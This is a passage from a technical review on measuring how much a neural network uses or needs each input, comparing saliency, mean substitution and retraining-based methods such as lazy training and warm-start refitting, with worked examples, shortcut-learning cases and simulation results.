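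Both rankings are correct. Raising $x_1$ by one unit while holding the other inputs fixed raises the output by 1, compared with 0.5 for $x_3$. Someone who must drop one of the two measurements and can refit the network should drop $x_1$.

### Identical inputs

If the correlation rises to 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ become copies of each other. Removing either one then leaves the error after retraining unchanged, but removing both raises it by 1, which is 80% of the variance of the target. The two zeros from retraining are each correct as long as the other copy stays, so they do not show that both inputs can be removed.

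Saliency has a different problem with copies. Any network of the form

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + 0.5x_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

makes perfect predictions, so the data no longer determine how the weight is divided. Three such networks get these scores:

| Weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Gradient | Mean substitution | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |
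| 3 and −2 | 3, −2 | 9, 4 | 0, 0 |

Someone choosing inputs can treat the differences between these rows as accidents of training, but they matter to the auditor. If one of the two thermometers in a room breaks, the network with weights of 3 and −2 will make much larger errors than the one that averages them.

One could also try to prevent the problem during training. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) weights the training examples to reduce the effect of correlated inputs on the final saliency scores. But this produces a different network, so it can't help audit an existing one.

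### Removing inputs in groups

Removing two inputs together is the obvious way to test whether they matter together. *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping* (Sun and Raskutti, 2024) defines relevance for a set of inputs in the same way as for a single input. For the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, this relevance is 1 both at a correlation of 0.9 and when the inputs are identical. Mean substitution of both inputs also gives 1, even for the network with weights of 3 and −2. Use and need now agree because no input outside the pair can replace it. In a linear model, the gap between use and need for a group depends only on how well the inputs outside the group predict those inside. Grouping redundant inputs is therefore a simple way to make the two approaches agree, but the group's score doesn't show which of its members the network relies on.

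Evaluating every possible group is infeasible, because the hospital's forty laboratory tests form 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and about a trillion subsets in all. In practice, someone has to choose the groups beforehand, using knowledge of the subject or correlations in the data. *Nonparametric variable importance using an augmented neural network with multi-task learning* reduces the computation by training a single network to estimate the importance of many subsets at once.

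Looking for correlated pairs can miss redundancy that involves three or more inputs. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of HDL cholesterol and non-HDL cholesterol. The two parts may be almost uncorrelated, but any two of the three numbers determine the third. The regression in the first step of partial retraining detects this, since $R_k^2$ is 1 for all three.

### Removing inputs one at a time

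Backward elimination with re-scoring can handle redundant inputs without predefined groups, but the order of removal does not rank inputs by relevance. If two inputs are identical, one is removed first even though both are equally informative.

The order of removal can also determine how many inputs are left. Suppose that the target depends only on total cholesterol, and the network receives all three cholesterol values. All three are tied at an initial retraining score of zero, so the scores don't show which one to remove first. If the procedure removes the total first, it must keep both HDL and non-HDL. If it removes HDL first, it can remove non-HDL next and keep only the total. Someone who has to pay for the inputs should break such ties by price and try more than one order.

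### Dividing the credit

Gao and colleagues, like Sun and Raskutti, point to Shapley values as an answer to relevance scores that vanish when inputs are correlated. The retraining version fits a new predictor to every subset of inputs, then averages the extra variance each input explains over all orderings of the inputs. The input $x_1$ adds 1 when it comes before $x_2$ and 0.19 when it comes after, which average 0.595. For $x_2$ the amounts are 0.81 and 0, which average 0.405, while $x_3$ always adds 0.25. The three values sum to 1.25, the full variance of the target. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were identical, each would get 0.5.

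This is a reasonable way to describe which inputs carry information about the target, but a poor guide to which inputs the network uses or needs. It ranks $x_2$ above $x_3$, although the network ignores $x_2$ and removing it does not hurt performance. It also divides the credit among copies of an input. With five copies of $x_1$, each would get 0.2, less than the 0.25 for $x_3$, so discarding every input that scores below $x_3$ would remove the most important signal entirely.

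Shapley values can also be computed without retraining. With mean substitution in the fixed network, they are 1, 0 and 0.25 for this example, the same as the ordinary mean-substitution scores. The value for $x_2$ is 0.405 with retraining and 0 without it, so $x_2$ is either the second most important input or irrelevant, depending on the version. A reader who sees "Shapley values" in a study therefore needs to check whether the predictor changed when inputs were missing.

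### The watermark

Redundancy makes retraining misleading when the network relies on an input that will later be missing. Suppose a real signal $s$ and a watermark $w$ are identical throughout the training data, both with mean zero and variance one, and the network has learned $\hat{y} = w$. If $w$ is removed, partial retraining moves its whole weight to $s$. The error doesn't rise, so the measured relevance of $w$ is zero. But if the original network is then used on images with no watermark, where $w$ is always zero, its output is also always zero. Its mean squared error is 1, no better than always guessing the average.

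The retraining score is correct, because a predictor can do without the watermark. But the error is measured after retraining has removed the network's dependence on the watermark, and the network in use still has that dependence. The gradient, which is 1 for $w$ and 0 for $s$, shows it immediately.

A well-known real case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs used to test image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to examine two classifiers that did well on this collection. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model that is not a neural network. LRP is a saliency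 method that starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

The most relevant pixels were on the horse and rider for the neural network, but on the tag in the lower left corner for the older Fisher vector classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by cutting the tag out of horse pictures, which weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably and left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

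Lapuschkin and colleagues did not measure the tag's relevance by retraining, but the neural network's performance gives a good idea of the likely result. It recognized horses well without depending on the tag, so the best achievable accuracy without tags can't be much lower than with them. By the definition of Williamson and colleagues, the tag would therefore have a relevance close to zero for these data. The older classifier would still probably miss horses in photographs without tags, as Lapuschkin and colleagues warn.

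Neural networks can learn the same kind of shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports high relevance on the watermark in a horse picture for VGG16, a standard image network, trained on the same collection. A single heatmap is weaker evidence than the cut-and-paste tests, but it fits the idea that reliance on a redundant cue depends on the network as well as the data. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), a pretrained VGG16 uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognize cartons in ImageNet. Many carton pictures also have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom right corner, but the network probably doesn't use those because the usual preprocessing crops them off.

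A watermark can also carry more information than the real signal. In the three-input example, let $x_1$ be the watermark and $x_2$ the real signal. Retraining then gives the watermark a relevance of 0.19, which looks like a reason to keep it. Someone has to know from another source that the watermark will be missing later, because neither approach can reveal this from the training data alone.

The two scores are most useful for finding shortcuts when compared. If an input has high saliency but low relevance under retraining, the network relies on it but could do without it. The input may be a harmless duplicate, like the second thermometer, or a watermark. In either case, switching to the refitted network removes the dependence with little loss of performance.

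### Testing whether saliency finds shortcuts

In recent studies, researchers plant a shortcut in the training images so that they know where it is and can control how common it is. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras, using a training set in which some zebra pictures had a watermark in a random corner. They averaged the saliency within named parts of each image, such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark", and ranked the parts.

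When a quarter of the zebra pictures had a watermark, the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3, close to the top, but test accuracy had changed by only 3.6%. That change grew to 50% as watermarks became more common. The small early change makes sense because a network that sees three quarters of its zebras without a watermark must also learn to recognize them in other ways. It can respond strongly to the watermark and still classify most zebras correctly without it. Someone who measured only accuracy would have thought the shortcut almost harmless until the network had come to depend on it.

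*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with small pictures of dogs, ships and automobiles. As a planted patch became more common in training, the network more often misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, and a larger share of the most salient pixels fell inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block, with one colour per class, in 0% to 100% of the training images. It trains a separate classifier at each of eleven rates, which makes it possible to check whether the scores of the real content fall as the network relies more on the blocks.

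These experiments compare saliency results with how a trained network behaves when the cue appears or disappears. They test whether saliency measures what the network uses, and the results of the first two support this, but none of them provides evidence about what the network needs. A planted cue is also easier to find than many real ones, because the researchers know what they are looking for.

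Inspecting maps by eye assumes that a person would recognize the shortcut. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) point out that networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans in which people can't see it. A map that correctly highlights the region the network uses may therefore look unremarkable. They propose detecting such shortcuts automatically, using correlations between rankings of image regions.

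*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that averaging many maps assumes the shortcut is in the same place in every image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had grouped similar heatmaps instead of averaging them, and got two groups for the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The method of Hinns and Martens avoids this assumption by averaging over everything labelled "watermark", wherever it is, but someone must first think to look for watermarks. Grouping heatmaps doesn't require such a guess, and it showed Lapuschkin and colleagues that their network recognized aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the images, which they had missed when inspecting heatmaps themselves. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

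Shortcuts in text allow a more direct test. *UNMASK* (2026) uses real examples in which a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. Suppose the word "Oscar" appears more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones. If a classifier mislabels negative reviews as positive more often when they contain "Oscar", it probably relies on the word. Using real examples avoids the problem of off-distribution inputs. But the test needs examples in which the cue and the label disagree, and there are none when the cue perfectly duplicates the real signal. It can also miss a shortcut if the classifier has memorized its training examples, because *UNMASK* applies this first test to the training data. Separating perfectly redundant inputs requires changing one of them, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari.

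### Deciding which inputs to pay for

Saliency can be just as misleading for someone choosing inputs. Suppose $x_1$ in the three-input example is a scan that costs 400 euros and $x_2$ is a blood test that costs 5. The network has learned to use the scan, so its gradient with respect to the blood test is zero, and a hospital that goes by gradients will drop the blood test and keep paying for the scan. If it dropped the scan instead and refitted the network, the predictions would still explain 85% of the target's variance, compared with only 20% without either input.

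The blood test's retraining score is also zero, so looking at that score alone would lead to the same mistake. The scan's scores, however, indicate that a cheaper solution exists. The scan has a mean-substitution score of 1 and a retraining score of 0.19, so other inputs can replace 81% of its contribution. The hospital can identify those inputs from the regression for $x_1$.

Gao and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in climate data. Using data from 40 runs of a climate simulation, they trained a network to predict winter precipitation in the southwestern United States from ten ocean climate indices, each the average sea-surface temperature anomaly in one region. Several of the indices describe El Niño and are almost perfectly correlated. Mean substitution gave two of these, Niño 3 and Niño 3.4, far higher scores than retraining did. Someone paying to measure each region separately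 would have good reason to rely on the lower scores from retraining.

Gao and colleagues add that their result agrees with other research suggesting that the predictive power of El Niño is often overstated. The scores for single indices support this only weakly, because if several indices are nearly identical, each will have a low retraining score even when El Niño is the best predictor. The right test would be to remove all the Niño indices together.

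### What counts as the right answer?

Researchers often compare relevance methods on simulated data, where they know how the inputs produce the target. The best-known such comparison for small networks is by Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. They objected that an earlier comparison of eight methods had used real ecological data, for which nobody knows the true importance of the inputs. In their own simulations, they measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one. A method that uses connection weights averaged a similarity of 0.92, while the others ranged from 0.28 to 0.74, with Garson's method, the most widely used in ecology, scoring lowest.

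The connection-weight method multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. For one hidden layer, the score of input $i$ is $\sum_j v_j w_{ji}$. As Koenen and Wright note, this ignores the biases and the nonlinear activation functions. The score is therefore the gradient the network would have if all its units were linear, so it measures how much the network uses the input.

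True importance in these simulations came from the numerical relationships that Olden and colleagues had built into the data. With redundant inputs, such relationships can imply more than one ranking. The three-input example has at least three:

| Possible definition of true importance | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in the formula for $y$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ |
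| Correlation with $y$ | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
| Loss after retraining | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | $x_3, x_1, x_2$ |

A connection-weight method would score perfectly under the first definition but rank the top two inputs wrongly under the last. The figure of 0.92 is good evidence that connection weights recovered the ranking built into those simulations, but it doesn't show that they would identify which inputs a predictor can do without.

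Later comparisons also make the 2004 result look less general. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, simulated linear, nonlinear and collinear data. Replacing inputs with random values ranked them correctly every time and did at least as well as connection weights. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticized the design of most earlier comparisons and found that Garson's method did better than connection weights in every simulated sample, the reverse of the 2004 result.

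Some relevance rankings are wrong by any of these definitions. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) tests a network on a standard problem with ten independent inputs, only five of which affect the target. The connection weights method ranked a useless input, $x_{10}$, above a useful one, $x_2$, and Garson's method ranked the useless $x_8$ above the useful $x_5$. The network itself probably didn't cause these errors, since a measure based on how its average output varies with each input ranked all five useful inputs at the top. Redundancy can't explain the errors either, because the inputs are independent, so methods that read relevance from the weights can fail even where use and need should agree.

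Gao and colleagues chose loss after retraining as the truth. Their simulated target was

$$y = 1.5x_1 + 1.2x_2 + x_3 + \text{noise}$$

with three further inputs that had no effect. All six inputs were normally distributed with variance one, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated. The true scores by this definition are $2.25(1-\rho^2)$, $1.44(1-\rho^2)$ and 1, while mean substitution should give 2.25, 1.44 and 1 at every correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$, the true scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are only 0.43 and 0.27, so $x_3$ is the most relevant input.

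They trained networks with 50 hidden units at increasing correlations and compared mean substitution with their own fast approximation to retraining. Over ten repetitions, the gap between the two methods closely followed the predicted values of $2.25\rho^2$ and $1.44\rho^2$. Sun and Raskutti repeated the simulation with another approximation and also found that mean substitution overestimates relevance more as the correlation rises. These experiments are strong evidence that the linear theory describes real networks on a linear problem. However, mean substitution overestimates relevance only if the standard is loss after retraining, and for the auditor the correct score is 2.25 at every correlation.

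Hooker and Mentch used the opposite standard in their ten-input simulation. There $x_1$ and $x_3$ had equal coefficients, so a correct method had to rank them equally, however strongly $x_1$ was correlated with $x_2$. They faulted permutation for ranking $x_1$ too high and recommended, among other remedies, removing inputs and retraining. By their standard, retraining would have ranked $x_1$ too low. At a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ would score about 0.017, compared with 0.083 for $x_3$ and 0.021 for $x_7$, whose coefficient is half that of $x_1$.

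## How closely a cheap refit matches full retraining

Partial retraining is only worth using if its scores come close to those of full retraining. Separating relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, as the method did in the first Nijmegen tests, is not enough. A short argument shows whether the scores can be too high or too low on the training data. The size of the error depends on the network, and the best measurements of it come from newer methods that also refit an already trained network.

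### Which way the refit errs

Take all networks of a given size that don't use input $k$, and call this set $\mathcal{G}_k$. Full retraining looks for the network in this set with the lowest training error, and Gao and colleagues define it as the method that finds this minimum. Partial retraining also ends with a network from $\mathcal{G}_k$, so its training error can't be lower:

$$E_{\text{train}}(\text{refitted network}) \;\ge\; \min_{g\,\in\,\mathcal{G}_k} E_{\text{train}}(g)$$

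Subtracting the original network's training error from both sides gives the same inequality for relevance, so the refit can overstate an input's relevance measured on training error but never understate it. This holds for any refit that keeps the network the same size. Unlike the earlier argument about the best possible predictor, this argument doesn't require plenty of data or an original network that was already optimal.

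Comparing a refit with full retraining requires the retraining to reach the minimum training error, which training from random weights often fails to do. If a refitted network has a lower training error than a retrained one, the retraining did not reach the minimum. The practitioner should then repeat the retraining or continue training from the refitted weights.

On test data the inequality can fail even when the retraining worked. Full retraining searches all of $\mathcal{G}_k$, and with few examples part of what it fits is noise. Partial retraining has less freedom, because it is fitted to reproduce hidden units the original network already learned. The refitted network may therefore predict new cases better than the retrained one, and so give the input a lower score. Gao and colleagues saw a sign of this when they estimated Shapley values from small samples. The values of unimportant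 inputs varied less with their own refitting method than with full retraining.

Romero and Sopena's *An Experimental Study of Several Decision Issues for Feature Selection* shows why measuring relevance on the training data is a bad idea, even though the direction of the error is known there. On their spirals problem, which had thirteen superfluous inputs, a retrained network could fit the training examples almost perfectly whichever input was missing. Every input therefore had a relevance of about zero, and this remained so for the first nine or ten removals. Choosing inputs by training error led to a test accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 99.9% when they measured the error on separate validation data.

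### What full retraining gains

The same experiments show how much a low-compute refit could improve on no refit. Romero and Sopena used backward elimination and trained either a single network at each step or a new one for every candidate input. They also varied when they stopped training and which data they used for the scores. The table gives the best accuracy for each version, with the number of remaining inputs in brackets.

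| Dataset | Inputs | Without retraining | With retraining | Training rounds without | Training rounds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals with added inputs | 15 | 92.3% (6) | 99.9% (3) | 14 | 120 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 92.1% (3) | 93.9% (3) | 18 | 190 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 33 | 92.8% (5) | 93.6% (5) | 32 | 561 |
| Sonar | 60 | 87.4% (57) | 89.7% (14) | 59 | 1,830 |

For $p$ inputs, the full search takes $p(p+1)/2$ training rounds instead of $p-1$. Each round in the validation-based versions consisted of 100 networks, so the full search on the sonar data required training 183,000 networks instead of 5,900.

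Retraining gave the best result on all four datasets, but the gain ranged from under one percentage point to more than seven. On the sonar data, its larger benefit was reducing the number of inputs needed, since accuracy without retraining was best when almost all of them remained. All the accuracies are probably a little too high, because Romero and Sopena used test error to decide how many inputs to keep. A difference as small as the one on the ionosphere data could be an accident of that choice. In the 2008 journal study, which used validation error to make the choice and included significance tests, retraining again gave the best results on the benchmark datasets.

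Neither study tested partial retraining. Romero and Sopena's 2008 review briefly describes it as a way to construct a new network with similar hidden activations, and does not count it among the methods that retrain. The experiments therefore show the gap between no retraining and full retraining, but not how much of that gap partial retraining would close.

### An input that only a nonlinear function can replace

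In some networks partial retraining closes none of the gap. Let $x_1$ be normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, let $x_2 = x_1^2 - 1$, and let the target be $x_2$ itself. Since $x_2$ is never below $-1$, a network with a single ReLU hidden unit can reproduce it exactly:

$$\hat{y} = \max(0,\; x_2 + 1) - 1$$

Now remove $x_2$. No information is lost, because $x_1$ determines $x_2$ completely. But partial retraining replaces the missing input with its best *linear* prediction, and the covariance of the two inputs is

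$$E[x_1 x_2] = E[x_1^3] - E[x_1] = 0$$

The best linear prediction of $x_2$ is therefore its average, zero, and the hidden unit receives a constant 1 in every case. Its output is constant too, so refitting the output layer can't help. The network always predicts zero, and its mean squared error is the variance of $x_2$:

$$E[x_1^4] - \big(E[x_1^2]\big)^2 = 3 - 1 = 2$$

The original error was zero, so $x_2$ gets a relevance of 2, which is the whole variance of the target. An input that nothing can replace would get the same score. $R_k^2$, the share of an input's variance that the other inputs predict linearly, is zero here, so it would not reveal the problem.

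A new network trained on $x_1$ alone does much better if it is large enough. With one ReLU unit, the lowest possible error is about 1.14, because the unit can fit only one arm of the parabola. With two units, one switching on above 0.8 and the other below $-0.8$, the error falls to about 0.07. More units can bring it as close to zero as we like. The true relevance of $x_2$ is therefore zero, and even retraining overstates it if the new network is too small.

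The refit fails because the only hidden unit had learned nothing about $x_1$. A wider network often has other units that respond to $x_1$ and switch on at different values of it, if only because their starting weights were random. Refitting the output layer can then combine these units into an approximate parabola. A small network that has learned only what it needs is therefore the worst case for partial retraining. The theory behind some of the newer methods also relies on the network being wide.

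### Lazy training

*Lazy training* is the method that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2022. It replaces the trained network with a linear approximation and refits that. The approximation is linear in the *weights*, so it can still be a nonlinear function of the inputs. For a network $f_\theta$ with trained weights $\theta$, the procedure for input $k$ is:

1. Replace input $k$ by its average in every training example. Call the altered example $\tilde{x}$.
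2. Run the trained network on the altered examples and record the errors that remain, $y - f_\theta(\tilde{x})$.
3. For each altered example, compute the derivative of the output with respect to every weight, $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\tilde{x})$.
4. Find the weight changes $\omega$ that best explain the remaining errors, with a penalty on large changes:

$$\Delta\theta = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}}\Big[y - f_\theta(\tilde{x}) - \omega\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(\tilde{x})\Big]^2 + \lambda\,\|\omega\|^2$$

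5. Add $\Delta\theta$ to the trained weights, and run the actual network with the new weights on held-out data. The rise in error is the relevance of input $k$.

Step 4 is a *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the coefficients. Like ordinary least squares, it can be solved directly. Gao and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on examples left out of the fit.

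For a network with one hidden layer, the derivatives in step 3 are $h_j$, the hidden activity, for the output weight $v_j$ and $v_j\,\varphi'(a_j)\,x_i$ for the input weight $w_{ji}$. The regression can thus change both layers at once and use a change in one to make up for an error in the other, which partial retraining can't do.

In a linear regression, the derivatives are the inputs. For the three-input network $\hat{y} = x_1 + 0.5x_3$, removing $x_1$ leaves an error of $x_1$, and regressing this error on $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives coefficients of 0.9 and 0. With a negligible penalty, lazy training therefore gives $0.9x_2 + 0.5x_3$, the same result as partial and full retraining.

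It also makes the same mistake in the squared-input example. With $x_2$ set to zero, only the derivative with respect to the weight of $x_1$ varies between examples, and it equals $x_1$. The remaining error is $x_1^2 - 1$, which is uncorrelated with $x_1$, so the regression changes nothing and the relevance is again 2.

Gao and colleagues prove that the error of the relevance estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Their proof assumes that the network's width and the penalty $\lambda$ both grow like $\sqrt{n}$, that large noise values are rare, and that the derivatives change smoothly with the weights. The last assumption excludes ReLU networks, which they used in their simulations.

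The theorem also has a condition that is stronger than it looks. If we take the gap between the ideal prediction without input $k$ and the prediction under mean substitution, multiply it by the weight derivatives, and add up over all examples, the total must stay bounded as $n$ grows. In the three-input example, the gap is $0.9x_2$ and the derivative for the weight of $x_2$ is $x_2$, so the total is about $0.9n$. The condition fails there, although lazy training gives the right answer. The method evidently works in cases that the theorem doesn't cover, so the experiments are a better reason to trust it.

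Gao and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples with a yes-or-no target and four independent inputs, two of them useless. The 95% confidence intervals from both lazy training and full retraining contained the true relevance about as often as they should. Lazy training took 0.6 seconds on average, including the choice of penalty, and retraining took 7.5 seconds. In a harder simulation with 100 inputs and a nonlinear target, lazy training came closer to the retraining score of $x_1$ than the other fast methods they tried. The time saving was smaller when they removed groups of inputs from a climate network with 220 sea-surface temperatures, where lazy training took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2.

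Gao and colleagues also built the linear approximation around random weights instead of the trained ones, and the relevance estimates became much less accurate and much more variable. This is good evidence for the idea behind partial retraining, that the original network's hidden units are still a useful starting point after an input is removed.

### Warm start with early stopping

A simpler alternative is to keep training the original network for a short time. Gao and colleagues tried this in a small pilot with a convolutional network that recognized handwritten digits. They removed random pixels and took a single training step from the trained weights. This gave almost the same accuracy as full retraining with a fifth of the computation.

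Sun and Raskutti developed the idea into a general method in 2024. They replace the removed inputs with their averages and continue gradient descent, the usual training method, from the original network's weights, which is called a *warm start*. They measure the error on a validation set after each pass through the training data and stop when it has not improved for several passes.

Each step moves the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the error most:

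$$\theta_{\tau+1} = \theta_\tau - \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}}\big(f_{\theta_\tau}(\tilde{x}) - y\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_\tau}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $\tau$ counts the steps and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. The derivatives are the same as in lazy training, but the method recomputes them after every step, so it follows the real network instead of a fixed linear approximation. Stopping early has much the same effect as the ridge penalty, because a few small steps can't move the weights far from their starting values.

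The theory explains why it helps to stop. Sun and Raskutti show that, up to a certain number of steps, the squared distance between the network and the ideal predictor without the removed inputs is at most

$$\frac{C}{\tau\,\varepsilon} + g(\tau)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The first term falls as training continues. The second term grows, because the network gradually moves away from its linear approximation. Beyond that number of steps, the network increasingly fits noise. The best stopping time depends on the noise level and on the ideal predictor, both of which are unknown, so in practice Sun and Raskutti rely on the validation set.

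With the best stopping time, the squared distance shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof requires bounded data and a wide enough network, but Sun and Raskutti give no formula for the width. The proof also assumes that the kernel, a measure of similarity between examples based on the weight derivatives, can represent both the original network and the ideal reduced predictor. They made this assumption for convenience, but it matters in the squared-input example, where the single-unit network can't represent the parabola. Giving $x_1$ a small weight $w$ raises the error from 2 to about $2 + w^2$, so gradient descent stays at its starting point, a local minimum, and the method also gives a relevance of 2.

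Sun and Raskutti tested the method on ReLU networks with hidden layers of 2,048 units. On simulated data with 100 inputs and 5,000 examples, it was more accurate than mean substitution and faster than full retraining. It was about as precise as lazy training but took far less time, because lazy training chooses its ridge penalty by cross-validation, which is very slow with so many examples. For Shapley values, which need a new predictor for every subset of inputs, the method was two to three times as fast as retraining.

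Sun and Raskutti also applied the method to 7,384 hourly records from a gas turbine in Turkey, using nine sensor readings to predict nitrogen oxide emissions. Individual sensors had low relevance scores because their readings were strongly correlated. The relevance scores and Shapley values were both close to those from full retraining, while mean substitution often gave higher values. This test is more realistic than the simulations, but it used only nine inputs, and full retraining would have been practical.

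### Classification and the test for a useless input

In July 2026, Singh and colleagues extended lazy training to yes-or-no targets. They kept the linear approximation but replaced the squared error with the logistic loss, which grows as the network's probability for the correct answer falls. The refit becomes a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which has a single best solution but no direct formula, so finding it requires a step-by-step search.

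Singh and colleagues modified the method partly to fix a problem with its confidence intervals. The relevance score varies from sample to sample by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and Gao and colleagues had proved only that the approximation error shrinks at the same rate. A confidence interval that accounts only for sampling variation could therefore be wrong, however large the sample. Singh and colleagues prove that the approximation error in their version shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

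This result assumes that the eigenvalues of the kernel fall off quickly, that the penalty lies in a suitable range, and that the number of weights grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}/\log n$. Gao and colleagues require nearly the opposite of the last condition, a wide network. The condition is also far from the experiments, which trained a network with about 3,000 weights on at most 5,000 examples, so $\sqrt{n}$ was at most about 71. A single network can't violate a condition on growth, but the theorem offers little assurance about a network of this size.

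Testing whether an input is useless is harder, because Sun and Raskutti warn that ordinary confidence intervals for the score fail when it is. The best predictors with and without the input are then the same function, and the term that normally gives the score its bell-shaped distribution vanishes. In their simulations, the intervals covered the true value close to 95% of the time, but coverage dropped sharply when two inputs became identical and the true relevance fell to zero. They recommend using different data for the two networks in this case.

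Singh and colleagues nevertheless base their test on the normal distribution in this situation. In their simulations with a 5% threshold, the test wrongly flagged a useless input as relevant in 5.9% of runs with a linear target and 4.7% with a nonlinear one, and it detected each of the nine useful inputs at least 96% of the time. These results are reassuring for similar data, but the proof doesn't explain them.

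They also compared the scores directly with full retraining. They trained a network to tell handwritten eights from nines, then replaced parts of the images with their average brightness. The scores are rises in logistic loss:

| Removed region | Full retraining | Lazy training | Mean substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 0.075 | 0.129 | 1.050 |
| One square of 7 by 7 pixels | 0.029 | 1.07 times as high | 4.10 times as high |

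For the bottom half, mean substitution overstates relevance fourteenfold. Lazy training removes about 94% of the excess but still overestimates relevance by 72%. Both methods err in the direction that the training-error argument predicts, although nothing guarantees this on test data. For the small square, the two refitted networks almost agree, perhaps because a smaller change to the input needs a smaller correction to the weights.

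The results for the other regions are less clear. Singh and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the same experiment. The lazy-training score for the top half is 0.0338 in one, which is statistically significant, and 0.0046 in the other, which is not. Retraining ranks the bottom-left quarter first. Lazy training agrees in only one account; in the other, it ranks the top-right quarter first. The agreement on the most important regions is therefore better evidence than the full ranking.

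The reported gain in speed is doubtful too. The final refit took 4.2 to 4.8 seconds per region, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining. Singh and colleagues call this two to four times faster, though the ratio was above five for the bottom-right quarter. But these times leave out the 30 additional fits per region used to choose the penalty, which took most of the total time. If each of those fits took more than 0.7 seconds, the whole procedure was slower than retraining for every region. Singh and colleagues suggest saving time by starting each fit from an earlier solution. With squared error, choosing the penalty takes less time because a single matrix decomposition can be reused for every penalty value.

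### How the newer methods differ from partial retraining

All these methods start from the trained network and correct it after removing an input. They differ in what they try to match and how they change the weights:

| | Partial retraining | Lazy training | Warm start with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the fit | Recorded incoming activities, then the old outputs or the labels | Labels | Labels |
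| Weights changed | One layer at a time | All together, in one regression | All together, in many small steps |
| Setting to choose | None | Ridge penalty | Stopping time |

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Sun and Raskutti cite the Nijmegen work. They arrived at a similar idea through the theory of very wide networks. Lazy training is mathematically closer to Optimal Brain Surgeon, the pruning method that uses second derivatives of the error. For squared error, one can approximate these by products of the same weight derivatives that lazy training uses.

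Partial retraining, the 1990s method, uses smaller regressions than lazy training. The digit network of Singh and colleagues has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and about 42,000 weights. Lazy training adjusts all the weights in a single regression, which is why it needs a penalty. The largest regression in partial retraining would have fewer than 784 coefficients. It would also avoid the need to choose a penalty, which took most of the time in the 2026 experiments. But none of the three newer studies compares its method with partial retraining, so their results don't show whether the simpler refit is accurate enough.

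The newer methods fit the labels, so they have the same weakness as partial retraining with labels when the original network stopped training too early. In the earlier example of a network that had never learned to use $x_2$, lazy training with a negligible penalty would give the same misleading score of $-0.073$. Giving the original network an additional fit would correct this, but the standard procedures in all three studies don't include one.

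The networks in these studies were small by current standards. Apart from the pilot on handwritten digits, they were fully connected, so every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Singh and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to future work, along with networks that have more weights than examples. They also note that the kernel in lazy training is a table with one row and one column per example. For the 500,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, it would have 250 billion entries.

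A warm start needs no such table and uses only ordinary training steps, so it is the easiest of these methods to apply to a large network. Its computation still grows with the number of inputs or groups scored, because each needs its own short training run.

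## Using retraining to test saliency maps

Researchers also use retraining to judge saliency maps. For a large network, nobody knows the correct map, so a common check is to delete the highest-ranked pixels and see how much the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall partly because the altered images are off-distribution. Hooker and colleagues therefore train a new network on the altered images before measuring accuracy, a method they call the *remove-and-retrain test*, or ROAR.

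### The procedure

To test a saliency method:

1. Train a network, and use the method to compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat step 3 with other random starting weights and average the results.
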